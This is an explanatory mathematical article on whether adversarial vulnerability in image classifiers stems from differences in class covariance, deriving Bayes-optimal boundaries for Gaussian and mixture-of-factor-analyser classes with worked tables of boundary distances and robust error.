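# Whether adversarial vulnerability follows from differences in class covariance

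## What are adversarial examples, class covariance and the optimal classifier?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that alters a classifier's decision. A classifier is any rule that assigns inputs, such as photographs, to classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Image classifiers built from neural networks are very easy to mislead in this way. Researchers have known this since about 2013 but still disagree about the cause.

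One proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability is a difference in covariance in the data, meaning a difference in how far each class spreads in each direction. Suppose the members of one class are nearly identical in one respect, while the members of the other class vary widely in that respect. The most accurate boundary between the classes may then lie very close to the first class, so that a tiny change moves an input from that class across it. If so, even an optimal classifier would be vulnerable.

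### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda and tested it on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. For each number in the image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would push the network towards a wrong answer, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. This corresponds to the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. People see no difference between the two pictures.

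Such small steps can have a large effect because they add up. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n numbers by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each number stays small, but the total shift grows with n, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The weakness is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early known cases to 1988, and to 2004 for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. It still considers mitigation an open challenge, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

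The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, and it is meaningful only once we specify how to measure that change. An input is a list of numbers called coordinates, such as the redness of one pixel. The Euclidean norm (L2) is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The largest-coordinate norm (L∞) is the biggest change to any one coordinate.

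The same attack can look rather different in the two norms. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 coordinates per picture, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Attacks on it are usually limited to 8/255, or about 0.03, in the largest-coordinate norm. An attacker who changes every coordinate by that amount moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, while two pictures of random noise typically lie about 22.6 apart.

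Clean error is the share of unattacked inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong when an attacker may change every input within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack at the usual budget, so its clean error is about 5% and its robust error is 100%.

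What fills the gap is a matter of distance. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its label switches from one class to another. An exact identity, which Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use in a slightly different form, links the boundary to the errors:

robust error = clean error + the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within ε of the boundary

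So the CIFAR-10 network had a decision boundary within 8/255 of essentially every picture it classified correctly. Instead of fixing a budget and counting errors, one can also find the smallest change to each input that flips the classifier's label. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods. The second is useful for comparing classifiers because it gives each one an average distance from the inputs to its boundary.

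### The shape of a class

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A cloud of points in the plane has a variance in every direction, which is found by projecting the points onto a line in that direction and computing the variance of their positions along it. A round cloud has the same variance in every direction, while a needle-shaped cloud has a large variance along its length and a tiny one across it.

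If the needle has a standard deviation of 2 along its length and 0.1 across, its variances in those directions are 4 and 0.01. If it is tilted by 45 degrees, the horizontal and vertical coordinates each have a variance of 2.005, and those two variances alone don't distinguish it from a round cloud. But the needle's two coordinates rise and fall together. Covariance measures this as the average product of the two coordinates' deviations from their means, which here is 1.995. The covariance matrix, written Σ, is a table of the variances and the covariance.

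| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal | 2.005 | 1.995 |
| vertical | 1.995 | 2.005 |

The table is enough to compute the variance in any direction. If v is an arrow of length one in that direction, the variance is vᵀΣv. An eigenvector of a matrix is an arrow that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. For the tilted needle, the eigenvectors are the diagonal (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and the opposite diagonal (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.01. The second is a low-variance direction, meaning that the class hardly varies along it. When two classes have different variances along a direction, the one with the smaller variance is the compact class there and the other is the spread-out class.

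The same applies to images, where a direction is a pattern of brightening and darkening across all the pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary little along a direction that brightens one pixel and darkens the next.

Real image classes are extremely thin. The participation ratio is a standard way to count the directions in which a cloud spreads substantially. It is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio is 2 for a round cloud in the plane and 1.005 for the needle. For the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 10, out of a possible 3,072. Two thin classes can still have equal covariances if they are thin in the same directions and to the same degree.

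### The optimal classifier and its boundary

Each class has a class-conditional distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs that belong to it. The density of this distribution at a point x is p1(x) for class 1 and p2(x) for class 2. If the two classes are equally common, the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1 is p1(x) / (p1(x) + p2(x)). The best guess at x is therefore class 1 if p1(x) exceeds p2(x), and class 2 otherwise.

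The rule that guesses this way everywhere is the Bayes-optimal classifier. No other rule can have a lower clean error, because this one has the best odds of being right at each point. It still makes mistakes where the classes overlap, since a point from class 1 can fall where class 2 is denser.

That definition does not account for an attacker. The rule with the lowest robust error, here called the robust-optimal classifier (papers often call it the adversarial Bayes classifier), can have a different boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some distributions the lowest possible robust error is higher than the lowest possible clean error, even when the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly.

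The Bayes-optimal boundary runs where p1(x) = p2(x), and covariance determines its shape. The clearest case is the one in which both classes are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve extended to many dimensions. With μ1 as the mean of class 1 and Σ1 as its covariance matrix, the logarithm of the density is

log p1(x) = −½ (x − μ1)ᵀ Σ1⁻¹ (x − μ1) − ½ log det Σ1 + constant

and class 2 has the same formula with μ2 and Σ2. Subtract one from the other and set the difference to zero. The only term with x in it twice is −½ xᵀ(Σ1⁻¹ − Σ2⁻¹)x. If the covariance matrices are equal, it vanishes. What remains is

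(μ1 − μ2)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x = constant

which describes a straight line in the plane and a flat surface in higher dimensions. If the matrices differ, the squared term survives and the boundary is quadratic: a circle, an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or one of their higher-dimensional relatives. (In special cases it breaks up into flat pieces, such as a pair of parallel lines.)

If two classes form round clouds in the plane, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 10 apart, the optimal boundary is the straight line halfway between them. A typical point has to move about 5 to cross it, which is a large change. If the clouds instead share a centre and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best straight line classifies only about 58% of points correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, because the means coincide. The optimal boundary is then a circle of radius 1.92 around the common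 centre, where the two densities are equal, and the best rule assigns every point inside it to the tighter class.

The optimal classifier's vulnerability depends on how close its boundary comes to the data points, and a curved boundary need not come close. The worrying case is a needle-shaped class. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, prove that if one Gaussian class becomes ever thinner in some direction while the other keeps some spread in every direction, almost every point of the thin class ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. They also point out that earlier analyses of adversarial examples in this setting assumed two Gaussians with the same covariance, which allows only flat boundaries.

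### Data or learning

The Bayes-optimal classifier helps identify whether adversarial vulnerability comes from the data or from learning. If tiny changes to an input can flip the optimal classifier's decision, the cause lies in the data, and a learner that aimed only at accuracy would reach the same fragile boundary even with unlimited examples and flawless training. If flipping the optimal classifier's decision takes large changes, but tiny ones are enough to fool a network trained on the same data, the cause lies in learning, because the network failed to find a better boundary that existed. Both causes can also occur together, when the optimal classifier is fragile and the network is even more so.

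Learning can fail for several reasons. The training procedure may settle on a poor boundary, or there may be too few examples to locate a good one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it in principle, but no algorithm of a broad type (those that work only from statistical averages over the data) can find it efficiently. So if the optimal classifier is robust, accuracy itself doesn't force the boundary too close to the data, but a robust classifier may still be hard to find.

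The test requires p1 and p2, which nobody knows for real photographs. Richardson and Weiss therefore built their own distributions and sampled realistic images from them, which let them attack the optimal classifier and trained networks on the same data. The test also requires a definition of a successful attack. Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction, whereas Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, also require that the input's true class stay the same.

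The main source for the covariance account is a paper by Richardson and Weiss, whose journal version is Richardson and Weiss (2021). The best-known rival account is that almost every point in a high-dimensional space can lie close to a boundary. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that attacks get easier as images gain pixels, but that real image classes are too tightly localised to fit the assumptions behind most of the proofs for this account. Other researchers blame flawed training, or features that predict the class well on clean data but not after a small perturbation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) credits the view about features to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. This view is closely related to the covariance account, since a direction in which one class hardly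 varies can be both highly informative and easy to disturb.

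## How does a small variance in one class bring the optimal boundary close to it?

The mechanism appears even in one dimension, with two equally common Gaussian classes both centred on zero. Class 1, the compact class, has standard deviation σ1, and class 2, the spread-out class, has a larger standard deviation σ2. Because the means are equal, the optimal classifier can use only the difference in spread to tell the classes apart.

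### Two bell curves with the same centre

The optimal boundary lies where the two densities are equal. Taking logarithms of both densities and dropping the constant they share gives

x²/(2σ1²) + ln σ1 = x²/(2σ2²) + ln σ2

where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for x gives two boundary points, b and −b, with

b² = 2 ln(σ2/σ1) / (1/σ1² − 1/σ2²)

The optimal classifier picks class 1 between the two points and class 2 outside them. This result is standard in the study of perception, where an observer has to decide whether a faint signal was present. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, give the optimal rule for two Gaussians with any means and unequal standard deviations. The formula for b² is the case with equal means.

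The heights of the two curves explain the formula. Each bell curve encloses an area of 1, so the narrower one is taller. At the centre, the density of the compact class is σ2/σ1 times that of the spread-out class. The compact density falls by a factor of e^(z²/2) at z standard deviations from the centre, while the spread-out density hardly changes. The curves cross where this factor equals σ2/σ1, at about z = √(2 ln(σ2/σ1)). If class 2 is 100 times wider than class 1, they cross only 3.04 of class 1's standard deviations from its centre. Because a bell curve falls so steeply, class 2 would have to be about 270,000 times wider than class 1 to push the boundary out to five standard deviations.

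So when σ1 is small, b is approximately σ1 × √(2 ln(σ2/σ1)). The first factor shrinks in step with σ1, and the second grows extremely slowly, so b goes to zero with σ1. Calculating directly from the exact formula, with σ2 fixed at 1, gives these values:

| σ1 | boundary distance b | b in units of σ1 | clean error, compact class | clean error, spread-out class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.216 | 2.16 | 3.1% | 17% |
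| 0.01 | 0.0304 | 3.04 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.0037 | 3.72 | 0.02% | 0.30% |

The boundary's position depends much less on the width of the spread-out class than on that of the compact class. When σ1 is 0.01, increasing class 2's standard deviation from 1 to 100 moves the boundary only from 0.030 to 0.043.

Class frequencies also have only a mild effect, because they enter through the same logarithm. Das and Geisler's general formula includes a term for them. With standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, making the compact class ten times as common as class 2 moves the boundary out to 0.037, and making it ten times rarer moves the boundary in to 0.021. If the compact class is more than 100 times rarer, the optimal classifier never picks it, because class 2 is more likely even at the centre.

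### Why accuracy improves while attacks get cheaper

In the table, as the compact class gets thinner, the distance from its centre to the boundary grows from 2.16 to 3.72 standard deviations, but the absolute distance falls from 0.216 to 0.0037, a factor of 58. The first change seems safer and the second much more dangerous.

As the variance of the compact class (class 1) shrinks, the optimal classifier becomes more accurate on both classes but easier to fool on class 1. Clean error on class 1 falls because it depends on how many standard deviations away the boundary is, and that number grows. Clean error on the spread-out class also falls, because its points are misclassified only if they land between −b and b, and that interval shrinks. An attacker, however, moves an existing point, and the perturbation budget limits that move in absolute units, such as brightness levels in an image. The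 boundary is now closer to class 1 in those units, so a smaller move can push a typical class 1 point across it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) analyses a related mismatch called "misalignment". In the paper's Gaussian model, the distances that matter for the data differ from the Euclidean distances that limit the attacker.

In the example with σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 1, every compact point that the classifier gets right lies within 0.0304 of a boundary point, because even a point at the exact centre has only that far to go. Half of the compact class lies within 0.024. A typical member of the spread-out class is about 0.67 from the centre and so about 0.64 from the boundary, more than twenty times further than any compact point. Here is what an attacker can do with various budgets, again calculated from the two densities:

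| perturbation budget ε | robust error, compact class | robust error, spread-out class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.02 | 30% | 4.0% |
| 0.031 | 100% | 4.9% |

An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can flip the decision on the entire compact class (class 1) but raises the error on the spread-out class (class 2) by only 2.5 percentage points. The boundary lies close to all of class 1 but only a small part of class 2. The average error over the two classes rises from 1.3% to 52%, slightly worse than guessing.

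The most accurate rule leaves little room around class 1 because nearby points can still be far more likely to belong to class 2. At x = 0.05, for example, a point is five of class 1's standard deviations from the centre, and the odds that it belongs to class 2 are about 2,700 to 1. A classifier that labelled such points class 1, to give that class more room, would be wrong about nearly all the unattacked points there. How much this would reduce overall accuracy depends on how often class 2 produces points in that region.

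### Classes with separate centres

Two classes with the same mean are an unusual case, and one might hope that moving their centres apart would solve the problem. Put the centre of the compact class at 0 and that of the spread-out class at d. Setting the densities equal now gives

x²/σ1² − (x − d)²/σ2² = 2 ln(σ2/σ1)

Suppose first that d is large compared with both standard deviations. The two terms on the left are then both large near the boundary and the logarithm is small beside them. Ignoring it leaves x/σ1 = (d − x)/σ2, which means that the boundary is the same number of standard deviations from each centre. Solving for x gives

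x ≈ dσ1 / (σ1 + σ2)

The boundary divides the distance d between the class centres in proportion to the two standard deviations, so it is closer to the centre of the compact class. If d = 5, σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 0.5, the boundary is 0.098 from the centre of the compact class and 4.9 from the centre of the other. If the standard deviations were equal, it would be 2.5 from each.

The exact answer is 0.102. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) derives both formulas in a study of how discarding training examples affects worst-class accuracy. It shows that the proportional rule gives the threshold at which both classes have the same error rate, and that this threshold is always closer to the compact class than the most accurate threshold is. The equal-error threshold is the same number of standard deviations from each mean, but the compact class's density there is still σ2/σ1 times higher,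 so the optimal boundary is a little further from the compact class.

The optimal boundary lies further from the compact centre than the proportional rule puts it, by an amount that depends on the gap between the centres. In an example from Vysogorets and colleagues, the centres are only 2 apart and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. The proportional rule puts the boundary 0.67 from the compact centre, with an error of 9.1% in both classes. The most accurate threshold is 0.83 away, with errors of 4.8% in the compact class and 12.1% in the other. The proportional rule is a poor guide here because the gap is not large compared with the wider class's standard deviation.

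Keeping the logarithm and solving the quadratic equation in full gives

x = [−dσ1² ± σ1σ2 √(d² + 2(σ2² − σ1²) ln(σ2/σ1))] / (σ2² − σ1²)

With d = 0 this reduces to ±b. The ± sign gives a second boundary point on the far side of the compact class, which the proportional rule leaves out. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that two Gaussian densities with unequal variances cross at exactly two points, one on each side of the narrower density's mean, wherever the other mean lies. In the example with d = 5, the far crossing is at −0.106, so the optimal classifier assigns only the strip from −0.106 to 0.102 to class 1.

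An attacker can therefore flip the decision on a point from the compact class by pushing it *away* from the centre of class 2, the spread-out class. A point at −0.2 is twenty standard deviations from the centre of the compact class and about ten from the centre of class 2. Both classes are very unlikely to produce such a point, but class 2 is far more likely to do so.

In the next table, d = 5 and σ2 = 0.5 stay fixed while the compact class shrinks. The distances come from the two formulas and are measured from the centre of the compact class.

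| σ1 | proportional rule | exact, towards class 2 | exact, far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 |

For any fixed σ1, the boundary's distance from the compact class grows roughly in proportion to the separation d between the centres. But the separation needed can be large. With σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 0.5, the centres would have to be about 127 apart for the compact class to have the 2.5 of clearance that equal standard deviations provide at a separation of 5. For any fixed separation, the clearance still goes to zero as σ1 does.

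High clean accuracy does not rule out a boundary this close to the compact class. At d = 5, σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 0.5, the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 10²² unattacked points from each class. Yet moving a typical member of the compact class by about 2% of the distance between the centres is enough to change its classification.

### The result in any number of dimensions

Richardson and Weiss's Lemma 1 (the "asymmetric Gaussian" case), their result on needle-shaped classes, extends the argument to any number of dimensions. Let σ1² be the smallest variance of class 1 in any direction, and suppose Σ2 has full rank, meaning that class 2 has some variance in every direction. As σ1 goes to zero, the share of class 1 lying within any fixed distance of the optimal boundary, however small, tends to 100%.

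The proof reduces the problem to the one-dimensional calculation. It follows the outline in the paper's appendix, but the boundary equation and the argument that a boundary point exists near each point of class 1 are newly derived here.

We rotate the coordinates so that one of them, t, measures position along v, and call the others s. The rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The class means have t-coordinates t1 and t2, and σ2 is now the standard deviation of class 2 along v.

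Within class 1, t and s are uncorrelated because v is a direction of smallest variance, and so an eigenvector of Σ1. If t had a non-zero covariance with some direction in s, tilting v slightly towards or away from that direction would lower the variance. Since class 1 is Gaussian, this makes t and s independent, so p1(t, s) = p1(t) p1(s).

In class 2, t and s may be dependent, but their joint density still factors as p2(t, s) = p2(t) p2(s|t), where p2(s|t) is the density of s among members of class 2 with a given t. If class 2 is Gaussian, p2(s|t) is also Gaussian, with a mean that changes linearly with t and a covariance matrix that does not depend on t.

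**Set the densities equal.** Writing out the two Gaussian densities in t, taking logarithms and multiplying by 2 gives

(t − t1)²/σ1² − (t − t2)²/σ2² − 2 ln(σ2/σ1) = 2[ln p1(s) − ln p2(s|t)]

The left-hand side is the one-dimensional problem with separate centres. The right-hand side measures how much better the remaining coordinates fit class 1 than class 2. The paper's appendix gives the right-hand side as ln p2(s|t) − ln p1(s|t), which has the opposite sign and lacks the factor of 2. This error does not affect the lemma, as the next step shows.

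**Let σ1 go to zero.** Multiply through by σ1² and rearrange:

(t − t1)² = σ1² × [(t − t2)²/σ2² + 2 ln(σ2/σ1) + 2 ln p1(s) − 2 ln p2(s|t)]

The optimal classifier picks class 1 where the left-hand side is smaller and class 2 where it is larger. Suppose σ1 shrinks while s and the classes' other parameters stay fixed. At t = t1 the left-hand side is zero. The logarithm of σ2/σ1 grows without limit, so the bracket eventually becomes positive and the classifier picks class 1. At t1 + δ, a small distance δ along v, the left-hand side stays at δ². The right-hand side goes to zero, because σ1² shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows and the other terms in the bracket stay finite. So the classifier eventually picks class 2 there, and the boundary must lie between t1 and t1 + δ. The same argument applies at t1 − δ.

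The t-coordinates of the points in class 1 have standard deviation σ1, so as σ1 shrinks, these points also gather around t1. Nearly every point in class 1 then lies close to t1, and so does a boundary point with the same s. A tiny move along v, with all the other coordinates unchanged, therefore takes the class 1 point across the boundary.

One low-variance direction is enough for this argument, though having many changes the distances. Richardson and Weiss stress that their theorems do not depend on the dimension of the input, unlike the rival explanation based on high-dimensional geometry.

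Adding a second coordinate, s, to the running example shows how the right-hand side of the boundary equation affects the boundary. Class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 along t and 1 along s, and class 2 is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 and the same centre. The classes fit s equally well, so the right-hand side is zero and the optimal boundary is a pair of parallel lines at t = ±0.030, just as in one dimension. If class 2 moves a distance of 5 along s, the second coordinate alone nearly separates the classes. For a class 1 point at s = 0, the right-hand side rises from 0 to 25, but the boundary moves out only to 0.058. Even strong evidence from another coordinate moves the boundary very little, because σ1² multiplies that evidence.

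### Why the second class must have full rank

The last step of the limit relied on ln p2(s|t) being finite. It is finite if class 2's covariance has full rank, because a Gaussian with some variance in every direction has a positive density everywhere. Without full rank, class 2 lies on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface, and the proof can fail in two ways.

Class 2 might also have no variance along v. If the two classes then form parallel sheets, one at t1 and the other at t2, class 2 has no density near class 1, so there is no basis for assigning points there to class 2. Richardson and Weiss use full rank to rule out this case.

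The other possibility is that class 2 varies along v, but s fully determines its position in that direction. Suppose that class 1 lies in a thin band around the horizontal axis of the plane, with a standard deviation of 1 along it, and that every member of class 2 lies exactly on the diagonal line t = s. Class 2 then has substantial variance along v, but its density is zero off the diagonal, so the optimal classifier picks class 2 on the diagonal and class 1 everywhere else. As the band gets thinner, the distance from a class 1 point at position s along the axis to the nearest class 2 point approaches |s|/√2. Half of class 1 is therefore more than about 0.48 away from class 2, however thin the band becomes.

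A weaker version of the same problem arises when class 2 has full rank but is thin in some slanting direction. Suppose class 1 still has a standard deviation of 0.01 along t and 1 along s. Class 2 has a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates, but they are so strongly correlated that s has a standard deviation of only 0.1 given t. For a compact point at s = 1, the boundary's nearer crossing along v is then at 0.093, compared with 0.030 when the coordinates of class 2 are uncorrelated. If the standard deviation of s given t is only 0.01, the crossing is at 0.50. The variance of class 2 along v is 1 in all three cases, so comparing the two classes' variances along v is not enough to determine how close the boundary comes. The limit is a good guide only if σ1 is small compared with the spread of class 2 in its thinnest direction.

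## What changes with many directions, curved data and data that are not Gaussian?

So far each class has been a single Gaussian, and in the proof it was thin in only one direction. Photographs fit neither assumption. Pictures of a face turning from left to right trace a curved path through the space of images, and a class of photographs is thin in thousands of directions at once. Richardson and Weiss handle curvature by building each class out of many Gaussians. They prove that the optimal boundary between such classes stays far from the data under one set of conditions and comes arbitrarily close under another.

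### A tractable model of curved data

The building block is a factor analyser, a Gaussian that spreads along a few directions and hardly at all in the others. It generates a point x as

x = Az + μ + η

Here μ is the mean image, and z is a short list of independent standard Gaussian numbers called factors. Each column of the matrix A is a pattern that one factor adds to or subtracts from the mean, and η is small independent noise in every coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ everywhere, the covariance matrix is AAᵀ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The points lie close to the flat surface through μ spanned by the columns of A. We call such a surface a subspace, although it need not pass through the origin.

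A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) contains many of these components, each with its own mean and its own A, and draws each point from one of them at random. Together the flat patches can approximate a curved surface, as short straight segments can approximate a circle. Twenty-five segments, each touching a circle of radius 1 at its midpoint, stay within 0.008 of the circle, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is wide enough to cover the gap.

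Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gave an exact procedure for fitting this model. Their components all share one set of noise variances, which they interpret as sensor noise, like that of a camera that adds the same noise whatever it photographs. In a footnote, they allow each component its own noise variances but warn that these can then no longer be interpreted as sensor noise. The choice matters a great deal for adversarial examples, because if the only noise came from the camera, both classes would be equally thin in the directions off their surfaces.

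Richardson and Weiss (2018) showed in *On GANs and GMMs* that the model is simple enough to fit to whole images. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 coordinates, so one unrestricted covariance matrix would have about 75 million free parameters. A factor analyser with 10 factors needs about 147,000, including its mean and noise, and computing its density requires inverting only a 10 by 10 matrix. Richardson and Weiss fitted 1,000 such components to photographs of celebrities' faces and found that individual columns of A controlled features such as glasses, facial hair and the direction of the light.

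The model generates blurrier faces than generative adversarial networks (GANs) do, but its faces cover the variety of real faces better. Richardson and Weiss sorted pictures into 100 groups of similar images and counted the groups whose share of the pictures differed significantly from their share of the training data. The count was 21 for the MFA model, 42 for the best GAN and 12 for real photographs held back from training.

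Other work supports the general picture. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls a single subspace too restrictive for most real data and a mixture of subspaces more realistic. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) treats a mixture of nearly flat Gaussians as a suitable local approximation to image data. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces, which may have different dimensions.

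### When the optimal boundary stays far away

Richardson and Weiss's Theorem 1 covers the simplest safe case, two round Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart. If σ is small compared with d, almost every point lies about d/2 from the optimal boundary. This holds in any number of dimensions, because a point's distance from the boundary depends only on its position along the line joining the means. If the earlier pair of round clouds, with σ = 1 and d = 10, were in 10,000 dimensions instead of two, a typical point would be 100 from its own mean but still 5, give or take 1, from the boundary.

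Theorem 2 extends this to MFA classes in which every component has the same noise σ. The distance d is now the smallest distance between any subspace of class 1 and any subspace of class 2. As σ goes to zero, for almost every point, no perturbation shorter than d/2 changes the optimal classifier's decision.

The proof starts with one component per class. The density at x adds up the contributions of all possible factor values z, and because everything is Gaussian the total depends on the best-fitting z:

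−2σ² log p(x) = min over z of [‖x − μ − Az‖² + σ²‖z‖²] + σ² log det(I + AᵀA/σ²) + constant

The constant is the same for both classes. The first term in the bracket, minimised over z, is the squared distance from x to the subspace. The second term vanishes as σ goes to zero. The ‖z‖² term has the wrong sign in the paper's appendix, but this makes no difference in the limit.

Richardson and Weiss assume that A1 and A2 have the same singular values, so both classes spread equally far along their own subspaces. The remaining terms, the log-determinants, are therefore equal and cancel. In the limit, the optimal rule picks the class whose subspace is nearer.

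A point from class 1 is almost on its own subspace and at least d from the other. A perturbation of length δ changes each distance by at most δ, so the point is then at most δ from its own subspace and at least d − δ from the other. If δ is below d/2, its own subspace is still nearer.

The two covariance matrices in this theorem can be very different, because A1 and A2 may point in different directions. Suppose that in three-dimensional space class 1 lies along a north–south line and class 2 lies along an east–west line that passes one unit above it. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 along its line and 0.01 in the other two directions. In the east–west direction, class 1's standard deviation is therefore a hundredth of class 2's. When class 2 was round and had the same centre as the compact class, the same ratio put the boundary 0.030 from that centre.

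Here a point at the centre of class 1 has to move 1.00 east or west before the decision flips, but its shortest route to the boundary is 0.5, straight up. Class 2 is very thin vertically, so it has almost no density at class 1's height. Lemma 1 does not apply, because it requires class 2 to keep some spread in every direction while class 1 gets thinner.

### Which of the assumptions matter

The assumption of equal singular values is unnecessary in the limit as σ goes to zero. The log-determinant grows only as fast as log(1/σ), and the formula multiplies it by σ², so the product goes to zero. The same holds if one class has more factors than the other. Suppose σ = 0.01, the subspaces are parallel and a distance of 1 apart, and class 2 spreads three times as far as class 1 along each of 10 factors. The log-determinants then differ by 22, but the boundary moves only 0.001 from the halfway point.

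*The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (Huang, Qiu and Calderbank, 2015) gives a similar result. It bounds the clean error of the optimal rule for two such Gaussians without requiring equal spreads. As the noise vanishes, the spreads along the subspaces affect only a constant factor in the bound, while how fast the bound falls depends on how many directions the subspaces share.

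For mixtures, Richardson and Weiss also assume that the components within a class are well separated and that a small perturbation never moves a point from one component to another. These assumptions fit a curved surface poorly, because neighbouring patches meet, but they can also be dropped. The log-density of a mixture of K components differs from the log-density of its best-fitting weighted component by at most log K, and multiplying by σ² again removes the difference in the limit. The rule becomes "pick the class with the nearest subspace", and the same argument about distances still holds.

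The guaranteed clearance is half of d only if the two classes have equal noise. If their noise levels σ1 and σ2 differ and shrink in a fixed ratio, the rule divides the distance to each class's subspace by that class's σ and compares the results. The guaranteed clearance of class 1 is then dσ1/(σ1 + σ2). This is the proportional rule for two distant bell curves, with subspaces in place of centres. If class 2 is 50 times noisier than class 1, the clearance of class 1 is about 2% of d.

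The guarantee is also empty if d is zero. Huang and colleagues give both classes a mean of zero, so their subspaces always meet at the origin. Even then, most points may be safe, because each point's distance to the boundary is at least half its distance to the other subspace. For example, if the subspaces are two lines that cross at 45 degrees, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along its line, then half of each class is more than 0.26 from the boundary as the noise goes to zero. In image space, which has 12,288 dimensions, two ten-dimensional subspaces in general position do not meet at all.

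In the theorem, d is the distance between infinite flat surfaces, but the data occupy only a patch of each. Class 2's surface, extended far beyond its data, might pass close to class 1 and make d misleadingly small. With finite noise this need not create a nearby boundary, because being 30 standard deviations out along a factor lowers the density as much as being 30 standard deviations off the surface, or 0.3 away from it when σ = 0.01.

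### When mixtures are vulnerable

Theorem 3 extends Lemma 1 to mixtures. If each component of class 1 becomes ever thinner in some direction while the components of class 2 keep full rank, almost every point of class 1 gets arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. The thin direction can differ between components, so it can change along a curved surface. Richardson and Weiss prove the theorem by applying Lemma 1 to the most likely component of each class at a given point.

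One broad component in class 2 is enough for this to happen, even if it is rare, because it gives class 2 some density at every point and its frequency affects the boundary only through a logarithm. In the one-dimensional example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, if only 1% of class 2 comes from the broad component and the rest lies far away, the boundary moves out from 0.030 to 0.043. A few highly unusual members of one class can therefore bring the optimal boundary close to nearly all members of the other.

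### Many thin directions at once

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated how many dimensions image data locally occupy. Depending on the method, their estimates were 13 to 38 of 784 dimensions for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 9 to 32 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. This leaves over 700 thin directions for MNIST and over 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

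Let both classes have mean zero, and let class 1 have standard deviation σ1 in k directions where class 2 has σ2. Suppose that the classes are identical in all other directions, so that those directions cancel. With r as the distance from the centre within the k directions, the densities are equal where

r²/(2σ1²) + k ln σ1 = r²/(2σ2²) + k ln σ2

This is the one-dimensional equation with k logarithms on each side instead of one. Solving for r gives a boundary of radius

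r = σ1√k × √(2 ln(σ2/σ1) / (1 − σ1²/σ2²))

which is √k times the one-dimensional boundary distance b. The points of class 1 move outwards too. Their squared distance from the centre is the sum of k squared coordinates and averages kσ1². For large k nearly all of them lie close to the radius σ1√k, in a shell whose thickness hardly depends on k. The shortest way to the boundary is straight outwards, and its length also grows with √k.

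With σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 1, the formula gives these values for a typical point of class 1:

| thin directions k | distance from centre | boundary radius | Euclidean gap | change needed per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 3,072 | 0.55 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 3.04 | 2.04 | 0.022 |

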